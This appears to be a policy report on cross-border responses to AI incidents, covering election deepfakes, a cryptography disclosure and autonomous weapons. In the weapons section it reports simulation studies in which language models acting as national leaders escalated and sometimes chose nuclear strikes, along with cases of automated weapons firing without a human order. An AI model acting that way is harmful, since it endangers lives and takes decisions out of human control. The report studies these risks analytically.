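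The UN already has a modest model in the directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents that it has kept since 2024. More than 100 governments have named officials in it, and UN staff regularly send test messages to see who answers. Governments can use the directory to find whom to call, but they are not obliged to call anyone. Adding AI contacts would cost little and would give a country such as Kenya or Peru a number for the responsible offices in Washington and Beijing, though it would still depend on their goodwill for an answer. Singapore's proposed pilot would go further by giving volunteers a common form for incident reports.

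Britain seems to want both a global agreement on AI and direct lines to Beijing. It plans to seek the agreement through its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Blaise Metreweli, the MI6 chief, argued for the direct lines in a speech in Qatar on 5 December. "We can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting," she said of Britain and China (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). She acknowledged that China is a challenge to Britain's security, and asked only for agreement on a few practical matters, including model testing and human control.

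Metreweli offered no plan for who would answer such a line, but her request is significant because her job includes spying on China. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026), she speaks well of discreet contacts with adversaries, who in her view are often just as worried about the changes under way. Intelligence services can often keep talking when ministers have publicly stopped, which would help with the problem of unanswered calls. They are less suitable as the main host of an AI channel, because the other side would reasonably suspect that each technical question was an attempt to collect secrets.

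A network of separate lines between pairs of governments, such as Britain and China, or the US and each of them, could grow faster than a global system. But messages would change as officials passed them along, and countries without a line would hear late or not at all. It may be most practical to build the US-China channel first and publish its message format, so that other governments can use it and join later. Karson and Koh leave room for more participants, but adding them would be easier if the US and China didn't design the channel around their own rivalry.

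### The cryptography warning

On the day of Metreweli's speech, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and had warned the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

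American officials had already briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses.

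In several ways this went better than the Medicare breach. The companies went to a government that could judge the finding, and a second government checked it. Any organisation could also start replacing old cryptography with the newer standards without knowing how the weaknesses worked, so keeping the methods secret hindered defenders fairly little. But the secrecy left people unsure how serious the findings were. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times then reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

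It is unclear which other governments received a private briefing. Britain has shared intelligence with the United States since the 1940s, and the warning seems to have gone through that channel. A central bank in Indonesia or a health ministry in Ghana may have first heard from the public announcement. Officials there can adopt the new standards too, but without knowing which algorithms are weak they can't tell which of their systems to replace first. They will probably also need longer, because they have fewer specialists and less money.

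China is the most awkward case. It uses much of the same internet cryptography, so the weakness is arguably a shared risk. But the weakness isn't an incident by Karson and Koh's definition, because nothing had happened yet, and American intelligence agencies may hope to use it before their rivals repair it. Few people would expect the US government to send the details to the Chinese government, whatever the channel's rules.

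That reluctance may delay attackers less than it seems to. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a Chinese laboratory with a strong enough model could probably do the same, and eventually so could a criminal group. The US government could keep the mathematics secret and still tell allies and all other countries at the same time which kinds of system to replace first. Such a list would help attackers somewhat, which is a reason to delay it until the most exposed systems are safe. There seems to be little reason to make a hospital wait longer because its government has weaker intelligence ties.

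## Responding to election deepfakes across borders

An electoral commission that learns of a deepfake usually has to persuade a foreign platform to remove it, sometimes with only a day or two left before people vote, whereas a hospital warned about weak cryptography can replace its own software. Three international networks share warnings about election deepfakes and the campaigns behind them, but only one is designed to reach the platforms.

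### Who may send an alert, and what the recipient must do

The EU's Rapid Response System (RRS) comes from the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement between online platforms, fact-checkers and civil society groups. Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok take part, but X does not, having left the Code in 2023. The system opens automatically four weeks before a vote and closes one week after it, according to the rules on the Code's *Elections* page.

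Fact-checkers who find a fake video of a candidate first report it through the same form as any other user. If their organisation has signed the Code or belongs to EDMO, they can then flag the video through a direct channel and discuss it with the platform's staff. The staff check it against the platform's own rules and decide whether to remove it, label it or leave it up. The Code does not require any of these outcomes. The European Commission helps with logistics, but neither it nor any other public authority may flag posts through this channel, so an electoral commission needs a separate way to report them.

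The EU Rapid Alert System (RAS), which began in March 2019, connects contact points in each member state through a shared website run by the EU's diplomatic service. A government or EU institution that notices an influence campaign can post its analysis there or alert the others. Each recipient then decides whether to warn its public, contact a platform or do nothing. The EU's auditors found in 2021 that the system had helped governments share information, but that nobody had yet used it to issue an alert or coordinate action. Its traffic is confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed since.

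The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (G7 RRM) dates from a 2018 summit. Its annual report for 2025 describes a network of the G7 countries and the EU, with Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Sweden and NATO as associate members. Each has a focal point, and Canada chairs the network and runs its secretariat. Members can monitor a threat together and agree to expose it in a joint statement, but the platforms do not belong to the network.

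| | RRS | RAS | G7 RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send an alert | Fact-checkers, civil society groups and EDMO | EU member states and institutions | Members and associate members |
| Who receives it | Platforms that signed the Code | Other member states and institutions | The other focal points |
| What the recipient must do | Review the post under its own rules | Decide for itself | Decide for itself |
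| When it runs | Four weeks before a vote to one week after | All year | All year |

### How often platforms act on a flag

The RRS started small, with EDMO counting 18 notifications in the 2024 European elections. The platforms answered all of them. They at least partly removed or banned content or accounts in 12 cases, applied labels in three and found no breach in the other three. EDMO thought the system performed well but noted that no major incident had tested it in the last hours before the vote.

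Fact-checkers and researchers have used it much more since. Democracy Reporting International's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a report on the first half of 2025, covers TikTok accounts that impersonated politicians or parties. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) examines Ireland's 2025 presidential election, and *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) examines Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election.

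| Election | What researchers reported | What the platforms did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Romania and Poland, 2025 | 606 TikTok accounts | Removed 414 |
| Ireland, 2025 | 177 items on five platforms | Acted on 87 |
| Hungary, 2026 | 1,739 items to Meta | Removed 73% |
| Hungary, 2026 | 15 advertisements to Google | Removed none |
| Hungary, 2026 | 105 TikTok accounts | Found no violations |

These figures are rough. In its report for the whole of 2025, Democracy Reporting International gave different totals for the same three elections, 482 accounts flagged and 394 removed, and did not explain the difference. TikTok's removal rate is 68% by the earlier count and 82% by the later one.

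The Irish results suggest that platforms act most reliably when a post is plainly illegal. Irish law forbids people to share pictures of their ballot papers before the polls close, and the platforms removed or blocked all 49 that EDMO's Irish team reported. They acted on only 38 (30%) of the other 128 items, including 13 of 26 reports of AI-generated content and 13 of 85 reports of election disinformation. A platform that ignores a notice about illegal content may become liable for it under EU law, whereas it risks much less by leaving up a false but legal claim.

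Platforms also applied their rules unevenly. TikTok removed one of five posts claiming that the Irish government had banned candidates from running, but left the other four up and couldn't explain why. Meta left up six versions of a fabricated quote from a High Court judge, even though the researchers had sent it a fact-check by its own Irish fact-checking partner.

Even with a clear rule, companies may fail to remove banned advertisements. Meta and Google both stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, so their staff need only decide whether an advertisement is political, not whether it is true. Meta still removed only 61% of the Hungarian advertisements that researchers reported. Google removed none of the reported advertisements, though the researchers considered them substantially identical to ones Meta had taken down.

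Speed was less of a problem. In Ireland, TikTok took an average of six hours to respond to a flag, Meta eight and LinkedIn about 20. In Hungary, Meta usually responded within a day, and within one or two hours on election day. But the researchers saw no activity on weekends before election day, so a fake that appeared on a Friday evening could do a lot of damage by Monday.

### Removed advertisements that came back

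Removing a video quickly achieves little if it returns the next day. In February 2026, unidentified people created a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"). It ran 121 advertisements for five AI-generated videos, all aimed at one Hungarian constituency with about 76,000 voters. The videos attacked the main opposition candidate and praised a small opposition party, apparently to split the opposition vote. The small party denied any connection to the page.

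Meta repeatedly stopped individual advertisements, but the page had at least one running at all times for 50 days. In 96% of cases, a new advertisement for the same video started the day the previous one ended or the next day. At one point, 17 advertisements promoted the same video. The main opposition candidate still won, although the most widely seen advertisement reached about 159,000 accounts, some of which presumably belonged to people outside the constituency.

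Operators could also move a video to another page. On 28 February, Meta finished removing ten advertisements for a video about a dead soldier. The same day, the video reappeared on a page created the day before. The new advertisement ran for more than three weeks and reached 76,831 accounts. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, found that Meta removed many Hungarian advertisements for being political but took no tougher action against the pages behind them.

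It would help if platforms applied a flag to every advertisement that uses the same video, rather than only to the one reported. They already use hashes to recognise known terrorist videos and could do the same here. Operators can defeat a simple hash by re-editing a video, and in Hungary some replaced an opening scene after Meta objected to violence. But most of the relaunched advertisements used identical files, so even simple matching would have made the campaign harder to run.

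The four-week window is also a weakness. Local organisations were using the RRS in Hungary from 16 March, according to ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. By then, Kutyakalandok had been advertising for 24 days. National authorities did not make up for the late start. After the vote, ODIHR called their coordination inadequate and noted that they had not acted on complaints about the online campaign.

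Snap elections leave even less time. Malta's prime minister called the May 2026 election 33 days before the vote, which left five days until the RRS was due to open. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the rapid response system during Malta’s 2026 general elections* describes how the Maltese team joined at short notice and learned the process from colleagues in Cyprus, who had just started using it for their own election. For Cyprus, MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* found that direct contact with platforms and the Commission brought much faster responses than ordinary reporting, but that enforcement against anonymous advertisers remained weak. Fact-checkers could avoid some of the rush if platforms gave them permanent accounts on the system instead of setting up access for each vote.

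### The faked withdrawal in Ireland

Ireland elected its president on Friday 24 October 2025. Earlier that week, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a video imitating the national broadcaster's news. In it, an AI-generated version of the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrew from the race, and a fake correspondent said the election was cancelled.

| Time | What happened | Hours until polls opened |
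|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, probably between noon and 4 pm | The video appears on Facebook | 63 to 67 |
| Late Tuesday, before midnight | Electoral Commission staff notice it and report it to Meta | More than 55 |
| By 4 am on Wednesday | Meta suspends the account | 51 |
| Wednesday | YouTube removes a channel with similar videos, which was still up that morning | 48 or fewer |

Art O'Leary, the commission's chief executive, gives the times for the report and the suspension in the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*. The upload time is an estimate based on the Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), which reports that the video was up for almost 12 hours and had nearly 30,000 views and 200 shares. If Meta took it down by 4 am, it must have appeared on Tuesday afternoon. The Irish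 Times also says that Meta acted after the Irish Independent contacted it, so it is unclear whose message prompted Meta to act.

O'Leary later told a parliamentary committee that his staff had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. That is hard to reconcile with the 12 hours. If the other times are right, the video had been up for several hours before the commission reported it, and Meta took only a few more to respond. In that case, earlier detection would have prevented more views than a faster response from Meta.

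The commission used Meta's priority channel for trusted organisations instead of the RRS. That worked for Facebook, but the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports that the video had also spread on X. Similar fakes were on YouTube, some for over a month, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. Signatories of the Code have committed to tell each other about operations that cross platforms. If Meta had alerted YouTube's staff during the night, they might have removed the channel before people woke up.

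This story was fairly easy to disprove because Connolly and the broadcaster could deny it at once, and any voter could check it against another news site. Connolly went on to win by a wide margin. A faked phone call between two politicians is much harder to disprove, because no third person would have heard the call.

### A recording in Slovakia, and the evidence on corrections

A recording of a supposed phone call appeared in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist, Monika Tódová. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak media had to observe a 48-hour campaign silence before the vote, which made a correction harder to spread. At the time, Meta's rule against manipulated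 media covered video but not audio.

Nobody has shown that the deepfake swung the election, though many articles have since treated it as if it did. Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points, but the winning party was already slightly ahead in many polls, and voters had plenty of other reasons for their choice. The case is better evidence that a platform needs a rule for each kind of fake before the campaign starts. If today's RRS had existed, a flag could have reached Meta within hours, but Meta's staff would have found that the recording didn't break the company's rule.

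There are several things that platforms, officials and courts can do about a fake.

| Action | Who takes it | How soon | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Platforms | Hours | Copies return, and supporters may call it censorship |
| Label | Platforms | Hours | People overlook it or lose it when they copy the file |
| Reduced distribution | Platforms | Minutes to hours | Users can't see it happen |
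| Public correction | Candidates, officials, journalists | Minutes to hours | It may not reach the people who saw the fake |
| Naming the sponsor | Governments | Days to months | The operators can carry on |
| Annulling the vote | Courts | Days to weeks | It cancels genuine votes too |

Corrections are the response with the best evidence behind them. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later, which would be long enough for an election. But the researchers showed participants the corrections, whereas a voter who saw a fake in a private chat may never come across one.

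Correcting a fake can also draw more attention to it. Canada tried to avoid this in its 2025 election, when officials held weekly briefings for journalists on the general tactics of foreign campaigns instead of responding to every false post. That seems a good policy for minor fakes. When thousands of people have already seen a fake video about the election being cancelled, officials risk little by publicly identifying it as fake.

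Warning labels work too, at least in experiments. Cameron Martel and David Rand found that fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Labeling a video only as "AI-generated" is less useful, because the label describes how someone made the video and not whether it is misleading. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that such labels made people trust headlines less, even when the headlines were true. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime still influenced viewers after they were warned that the specific video was fake.

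Labels are often hard to notice. YouTube labelled seven of the nine AI-generated items that O'Brien and Culloty's team reported. On one video urging people to spoil their votes, the label was in the bottom corner and did not cover the picture. Downloaded copies of labelled videos did not include the label.

Timing matters for all of these measures. On X, users can write notes that add context to a misleading post. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the post's whole life, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

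When a platform removes a deepfake, it prevents further views of that copy. The wider effect is harder to measure, but Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 provides some evidence. Stefan McCabe and colleagues found that less misinformation circulated afterwards, including among people who had followed those accounts, but they couldn't fully separate the effect of the removals from that of other changes that month. EDMO would reserve removal for exceptional situations, such as illegal conduct or a high risk of imminent harm. In its view, unexplained removals invite conspiracy theories and can make martyrs of people who post disinformation.

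Reduced distribution has the weakest public evidence because platforms rarely release the data outsiders would need to evaluate it. It is still probably the best first response to an unverified recording that appears close to a vote. A platform could stop recommending the recording for a few hours while experts examine it, then resume if it proves genuine. To keep this from becoming secret censorship, the platform should tell the person who posted the recording and publish the decision afterwards.

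### Moldova and the value of naming a sponsor

Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025 was the first that members of the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism monitored together in real time. According to the mechanism's report on the election, their analysts worked in consultation with the Moldovan government and found more than 450 pieces of manipulative content, which they linked with high confidence to known Russian operations.

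Publishing more did not reliably bring an operation more viewers. Operation Undercut published a great deal but drew little engagement. Storm-1516 produced less, yet an English version of its videos of people throwing away or burning opposition ballots had at least five million views on X. Another of its videos, which falsely claimed that men aged 25 to 50 could no longer leave Moldova, had more than 2.7 million views. Both were in English, so many of the viewers were probably not Moldovan voters.

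Removal had a short-lived effect here as well. Operation Undercut lost its network of X accounts on 22 September, six days before the vote, and had a new one running within 24 hours.

The joint monitoring may have helped Moldovan officials during the campaign, since they were in contact with the analysts, but it gave voters no warning. Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) releases report on joint monitoring* (2026) announced the public report on 17 April 2026, 201 days after the election. The governing pro-European party had kept its majority. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Moldova’s parliamentary elections were competitive but campaign marred by cyberattacks, illegal funding* (2025) reports that international observers called the vote competitive but marred by foreign interference, cyberattacks and disinformation.

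The G7 RRM's public statements in 2025 were not early warnings either, because in all three the network drew attention to statements that individual members had already made. In January it exposed covert work by the Russian state broadcaster RT and a Russian company, the Social Design Agency. The August and September statements were mainly about governments threatening critics abroad, including Hong Kong's arrest warrants for activists and Iran's attempts to kill or kidnap opponents. The Hong Kong statement came two weeks after the warrants, so members would need to agree much faster to expose a fake in the last days of a campaign.

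There is little sign that naming a campaign's sponsor stops it. Western governments and researchers had publicly identified Operation Overload well before the Moldovan election, and it was active again in Germany the following summer. Exposure can still help newsrooms recognise the next fake and gives governments grounds for sanctions. Those benefits build up over months, so governments should keep publishing such findings between elections but not rely on them to counter a recording that appears two days before a vote.

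### Annulling the vote in Romania

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok. On 4 December, the president released intelligence documents describing thousands of coordinated accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

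The Romanian case shows what a court can do when a response comes too late, although deepfakes were not the main issue. Annulment is the only action in the table that can undo a result, but it also throws out millions of honest votes, and judges have to decide quickly on evidence that may be incomplete. Later that December, Romanian journalists reported that a rival party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu, which complicated the account of a foreign operation. The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, advised in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

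The manipulation continued after the annulment. Before the new election in May 2025, Democracy Reporting International found 323 TikTok accounts of doubtful authenticity in Romania. About 35% of them supported Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from standing. Nicușor Dan, a pro-European mayor, won the election.

Courts need the power to annul a vote in cases such as large-scale ballot fraud. For online manipulation, they should probably require public evidence that the manipulation could have changed the result, which is very difficult to provide. Even in Romania, nobody knows how many people voted for Georgescu because of coordinated accounts.

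### The censorship dispute

Critics object that the RRS gives EU-funded groups a privileged way to have speech taken down during an election, a view that Brussels Signal's *Who is behind DSA’s hunt for so-called ‘disinformation’ on Hungary?* (2026) reported before the Hungarian vote. Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on ‘disinformation’ ahead of Hungary elections* (2026) went further, describing the system as a way for Brussels to "require" platforms to act, but the RRS rules contradict this claim.

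In a July 2025 staff report, the US House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, argued more broadly that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits speech far beyond Europe. Platforms tend to use one set of rules worldwide, so a rule they tighten to satisfy Brussels also affects what Americans can post. The committee also doubted that the EU's voluntary codes are really voluntary. In December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, from the United States over what it called censorship of Americans.

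EDMO calls the charge against the RRS nonsense, because only the platforms decide whether to remove, label or downgrade a post. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, also described the system as voluntary and said that its 44 signatories had decided to activate it for Hungary, according to Gript. The record mostly supports them, because the platforms don't seem to have felt compelled to obey. They took no action on 72 of the 85 reports of election disinformation in Ireland, and Google didn't even reply in writing to the Hungarian researchers.

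But the formal answer doesn't fully resolve the objection. The Commission chairs the Code's taskforce and also enforces the DSA, under which it can fine a platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A cautious company might remove some lawful posts to stay on good terms with its regulator. EDMO's national hubs work independently but receive EU money. For a long time, the public also had little information about who flagged what, and EDMO accepts that this secrecy allowed legitimate concerns to grow alongside the false claims.

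Even users of the system have described it differently. Voltsichina and colleagues write that the Commission activates and coordinates the RRS, while O'Brien and Culloty updated their report to clarify that the Code's signatories establish it.

EDMO now asks its hubs to announce when they join the RRS, publish the notifications they send and report afterwards on what the platforms did. Its hubs followed this advice in Hungary, Malta and Cyprus. This disclosure is the most useful reply to the critics, because it lets anyone check whether the notifications favour one party. Publishing the platform's reason for each decision would also help.

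The objection applies more strongly to the private channels that electoral commissions use, because there a public body asks a company to take down speech. Ireland's media regulator avoids this, as its chairperson told parliament that its role was to check whether platforms had acted appropriately, not to request removals. The Electoral Commission did report the video of the fake withdrawal, which few people would defend. But a commission under government control could misuse the same channel, so electoral commissions should publish their requests too, at the latest once the vote is over.

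### The United States before the 2026 midterms

In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. County officials said the same day that it was fake. A day later, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly attributed it to Russian actors. This public correction came much faster than anything the G7 RRM published about Moldova.

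In 2025, the Trump administration closed or cut back most of the offices that did such work. In February, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That month, CISA also suspended staff who worked on election disinformation and stopped funding a network that shared threat information with local election offices. In April, the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda. In August, the director of national intelligence announced cuts to the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. Officials argued that these offices had wasted money, duplicated other work or helped censor Americans.

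The State Department also ended agreements with European governments on countering foreign disinformation. As a result, European analysts who discover a fake aimed at American voters have fewer people to call in Washington, and they hear less from US intelligence about campaigns aimed at Europe.

This left much of the work for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 to state and county officials. By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes, most of which require a label. These laws can deter a local campaign consultant but not an anonymous operator abroad. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws, one of which would have made large platforms block some election deepfakes. Platforms still had their own rules, but Meta had replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users.

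The United States also had no counterpart to the RRS, with its fixed dates and published list of who may flag content. A county clerk who found a fake on election day could use the platform's ordinary reporting form or call a contact at the company, if they had one. Foreign governments can still reach Washington through the G7 RRM, since the United States remains a member and jointly led one of its working groups in 2025. But the American focal point can pass a warning only to offices that still exist, and it may take several more calls to reach the county clerk who needs it.

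## Responding to incidents with autonomous weapons

Two armed drones that mistake each other's movements for an attack could exchange fire within seconds, before any officer knows they have met, whereas a county clerk who finds a faked video on election day still has a few hours to act.

### How two machines could start a fight

Suppose two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats. Each boat may defend itself without asking a person first.

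| Time | What happens | How it looks to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Boat A swerves around a fishing net and heads towards boat B | The start of an attack |
| 4 seconds | B points its gun at A and jams its radio | Preparation to fire |
| 6 seconds | A fires | An unprovoked attack |
| 20 seconds | Two boats near B fire at A and at a crewed ship behind it | A coordinated assault |
| 3 minutes | Officers in both capitals get their first report | The enemy started it |

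Nobody ordered the fight, and neither boat malfunctioned. It resulted from the interaction between the two navies' programs, which neither navy could have tested because neither had the other's software. Each side's log would record a hostile act by the other. By the time officers read the logs, sailors on the crewed ship might be dead, and three boats opening fire within seconds of one another would look like a planned attack.

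### War games and simulations

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored this danger with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future crisis where armed forces widely used AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much their systems could do without a human.

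That second result is worrying because a rival can't see such a setting from outside, and a machine that acts alone is more likely to fire before anyone notices a mistake. But this was a single war game with imagined technology, so it can't be used to estimate how often unintended escalation would happen, only to show how it might.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight countries with no human players. In each simulation, the same language model ran all eight countries, which chose among 27 actions, from talks to nuclear strikes, over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear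 weapons.

Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones are not obviously less prone to escalation. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between more recent models. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of them. Both experiments put language models in the place of national leaders, so they are more relevant to the risks of AI advisers than to an incident between two patrol boats. RAND's game is closer to that kind of incident, but it is the smallest of the three studies.

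### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

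He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the system, which was new. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, found nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket engines.

Petrov did not control any missiles, and the officers above him might also have doubted the alarm. He later said he had been far from certain that it was false. Still, his decision allowed time for a second instrument to contradict the first. A program instructed to respond to any launch would not have treated a report of only five missiles as suspicious unless a programmer had anticipated that case.

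Waiting to fire protects people when better evidence is on its way. It doesn't help a ship's crew with ten seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is why navies have used automatic close-range guns for decades. But an uncrewed boat on a peacetime patrol can hold fire, because the navy can replace the boat if it is lost.

### Seconds to minutes

No government can respond to the first seconds of a clash, so engineers and commanders have to build the response into the weapon. The main options appear in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). According to the draft, states should limit which types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should also make sure they can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself.

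A geographic limit is the simplest of these safeguards. The weapon compares its position with a stored boundary and does not attack beyond it. An enemy can broadcast false satellite navigation signals, so the weapon needs a second way to determine its position.

An automatic stand-down makes the weapon stop after a set number of shots or a set time and wait for a person. Stock exchanges use a similar idea. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by several per cent in minutes. A Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Unlike the exchange, which could stop everyone at once, a navy can stop only its own boats. An enemy who knows the rule could also provoke a boat into using up its shots and then attack it. Stand-downs therefore seem best suited to peacetime patrols, where the main danger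 is an accident.

Overriding an autonomous weapon is difficult in practice. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers, who had very little time, trusted it. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who studies autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had been ordered only to make their launchers ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

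Human override also needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. Limits built into the weapon are more dependable because they still work when the link is lost.

### Hours

Once officers know about a clash, they have to persuade the other side that nobody ordered it, which can be slow. On 9 March 2022, for example, an Indian cruise missile without a warhead flew into Pakistan and crashed more than 100 kilometres from the border. The two armies have a hotline, but India did not publicly acknowledge the launch until 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military had announced it. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately. Nobody died and Pakistan did not retaliate, but for two days the two nuclear-armed countries had relied on Pakistan's restraint to avoid escalation.

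In a useful first message, the sender would identify the weapon that fired, state that no commander had ordered the attack, and promise evidence later. Such a message is easy to send even if it is false, so the sender should also do something the other side can observe, such as pulling back every boat of the same type. The two governments could then publish a joint statement that the attack was unintended, which would make it easier for both to resist domestic demands for revenge.

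Even without an agreement, leaders sometimes give each other a way to back down by treating an attack as a mistake. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump publicly suggested that an Iranian officer had made a mistake, although Iran said it had fired deliberately. Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have found it much harder to hold off on a military response.

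The US and Chinese armed forces are trying to improve their own arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Their existing telephone link requires too much notice to be useful in a clash between drones. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides said their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the planned channel for AI incidents.

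ABC News describes the Chinese statement as light on details, and nothing in it indicates whether the memorandum will cover autonomous systems. The Russian magazine Profile's *США и Китай готовят меморандум* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 15 November that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks. Negotiators hoped for a deal in time for the Shenzhen summit four days later. It is unconfirmed whether the United States and China have signed the memorandum since. The two countries already have a 2014 memorandum on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and extending those rules to uncrewed vessels would be a modest and useful step.

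### Months

Inquiries come next, and they can overturn the first explanation. India initially blamed the 2022 missile launch on a technical malfunction. That August, it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found they had not followed procedures. India had refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation, so outsiders could not check the findings. Even a finished report can stay secret when publishing it would be awkward for a government, as the inquiry into the Minab school strike shows.

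Sanctions are slow, and the UN Security Council can't impose them on any of its five permanent members, since each has a veto. Individual suppliers can move faster. In October 2020, Canada suspended exports of drone cameras to Turkey because of reports that Azerbaijan was using them against Armenian forces. It cancelled the permits the following April, after an investigation. By then the fighting was over, and a Turkish company had developed a replacement.

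Armed forces can also withdraw a weapon themselves. The US military grounded its Osprey fleet for about three months after a crash off Japan in November 2023 killed eight people. If an army knows which mode of an autonomous weapon was at fault, it might only need to remove that mode with a software update. An army at war is much less likely to do either, especially if the weapon otherwise works well.

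### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with crewed ships. In the 1960s, their navies followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other's ships and flew low over their decks. In 1967 a US destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Either navy could have mistaken such behaviour for the start of a war.

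The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It set rules for how captains should behave when their ships met, but did not limit the number of ships or where they could go. The two navies reviewed incidents every year, mostly out of public view. Several of the agreement's rules could apply to uncrewed vessels, though they would need some adapting.

| Rule for crewed ships in 1972 | Possible version for autonomous vessels |
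|---|---|
| Stay far enough away to avoid a collision | A minimum distance in the navigation software |
| Don't simulate an attack by aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes | A block on aiming weapons without a human order |
| Use agreed signals to show what the ship is about to do | A standard radio signal that identifies the vessel as uncrewed |
| Give three to five days' notice of actions that endanger ships or aircraft | Notice of areas where armed drones will operate |
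| Meet every year to review the agreement | Exchange logs of clashes and near misses |

Naval officers generally credit the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement with reducing dangerous encounters, although relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters.

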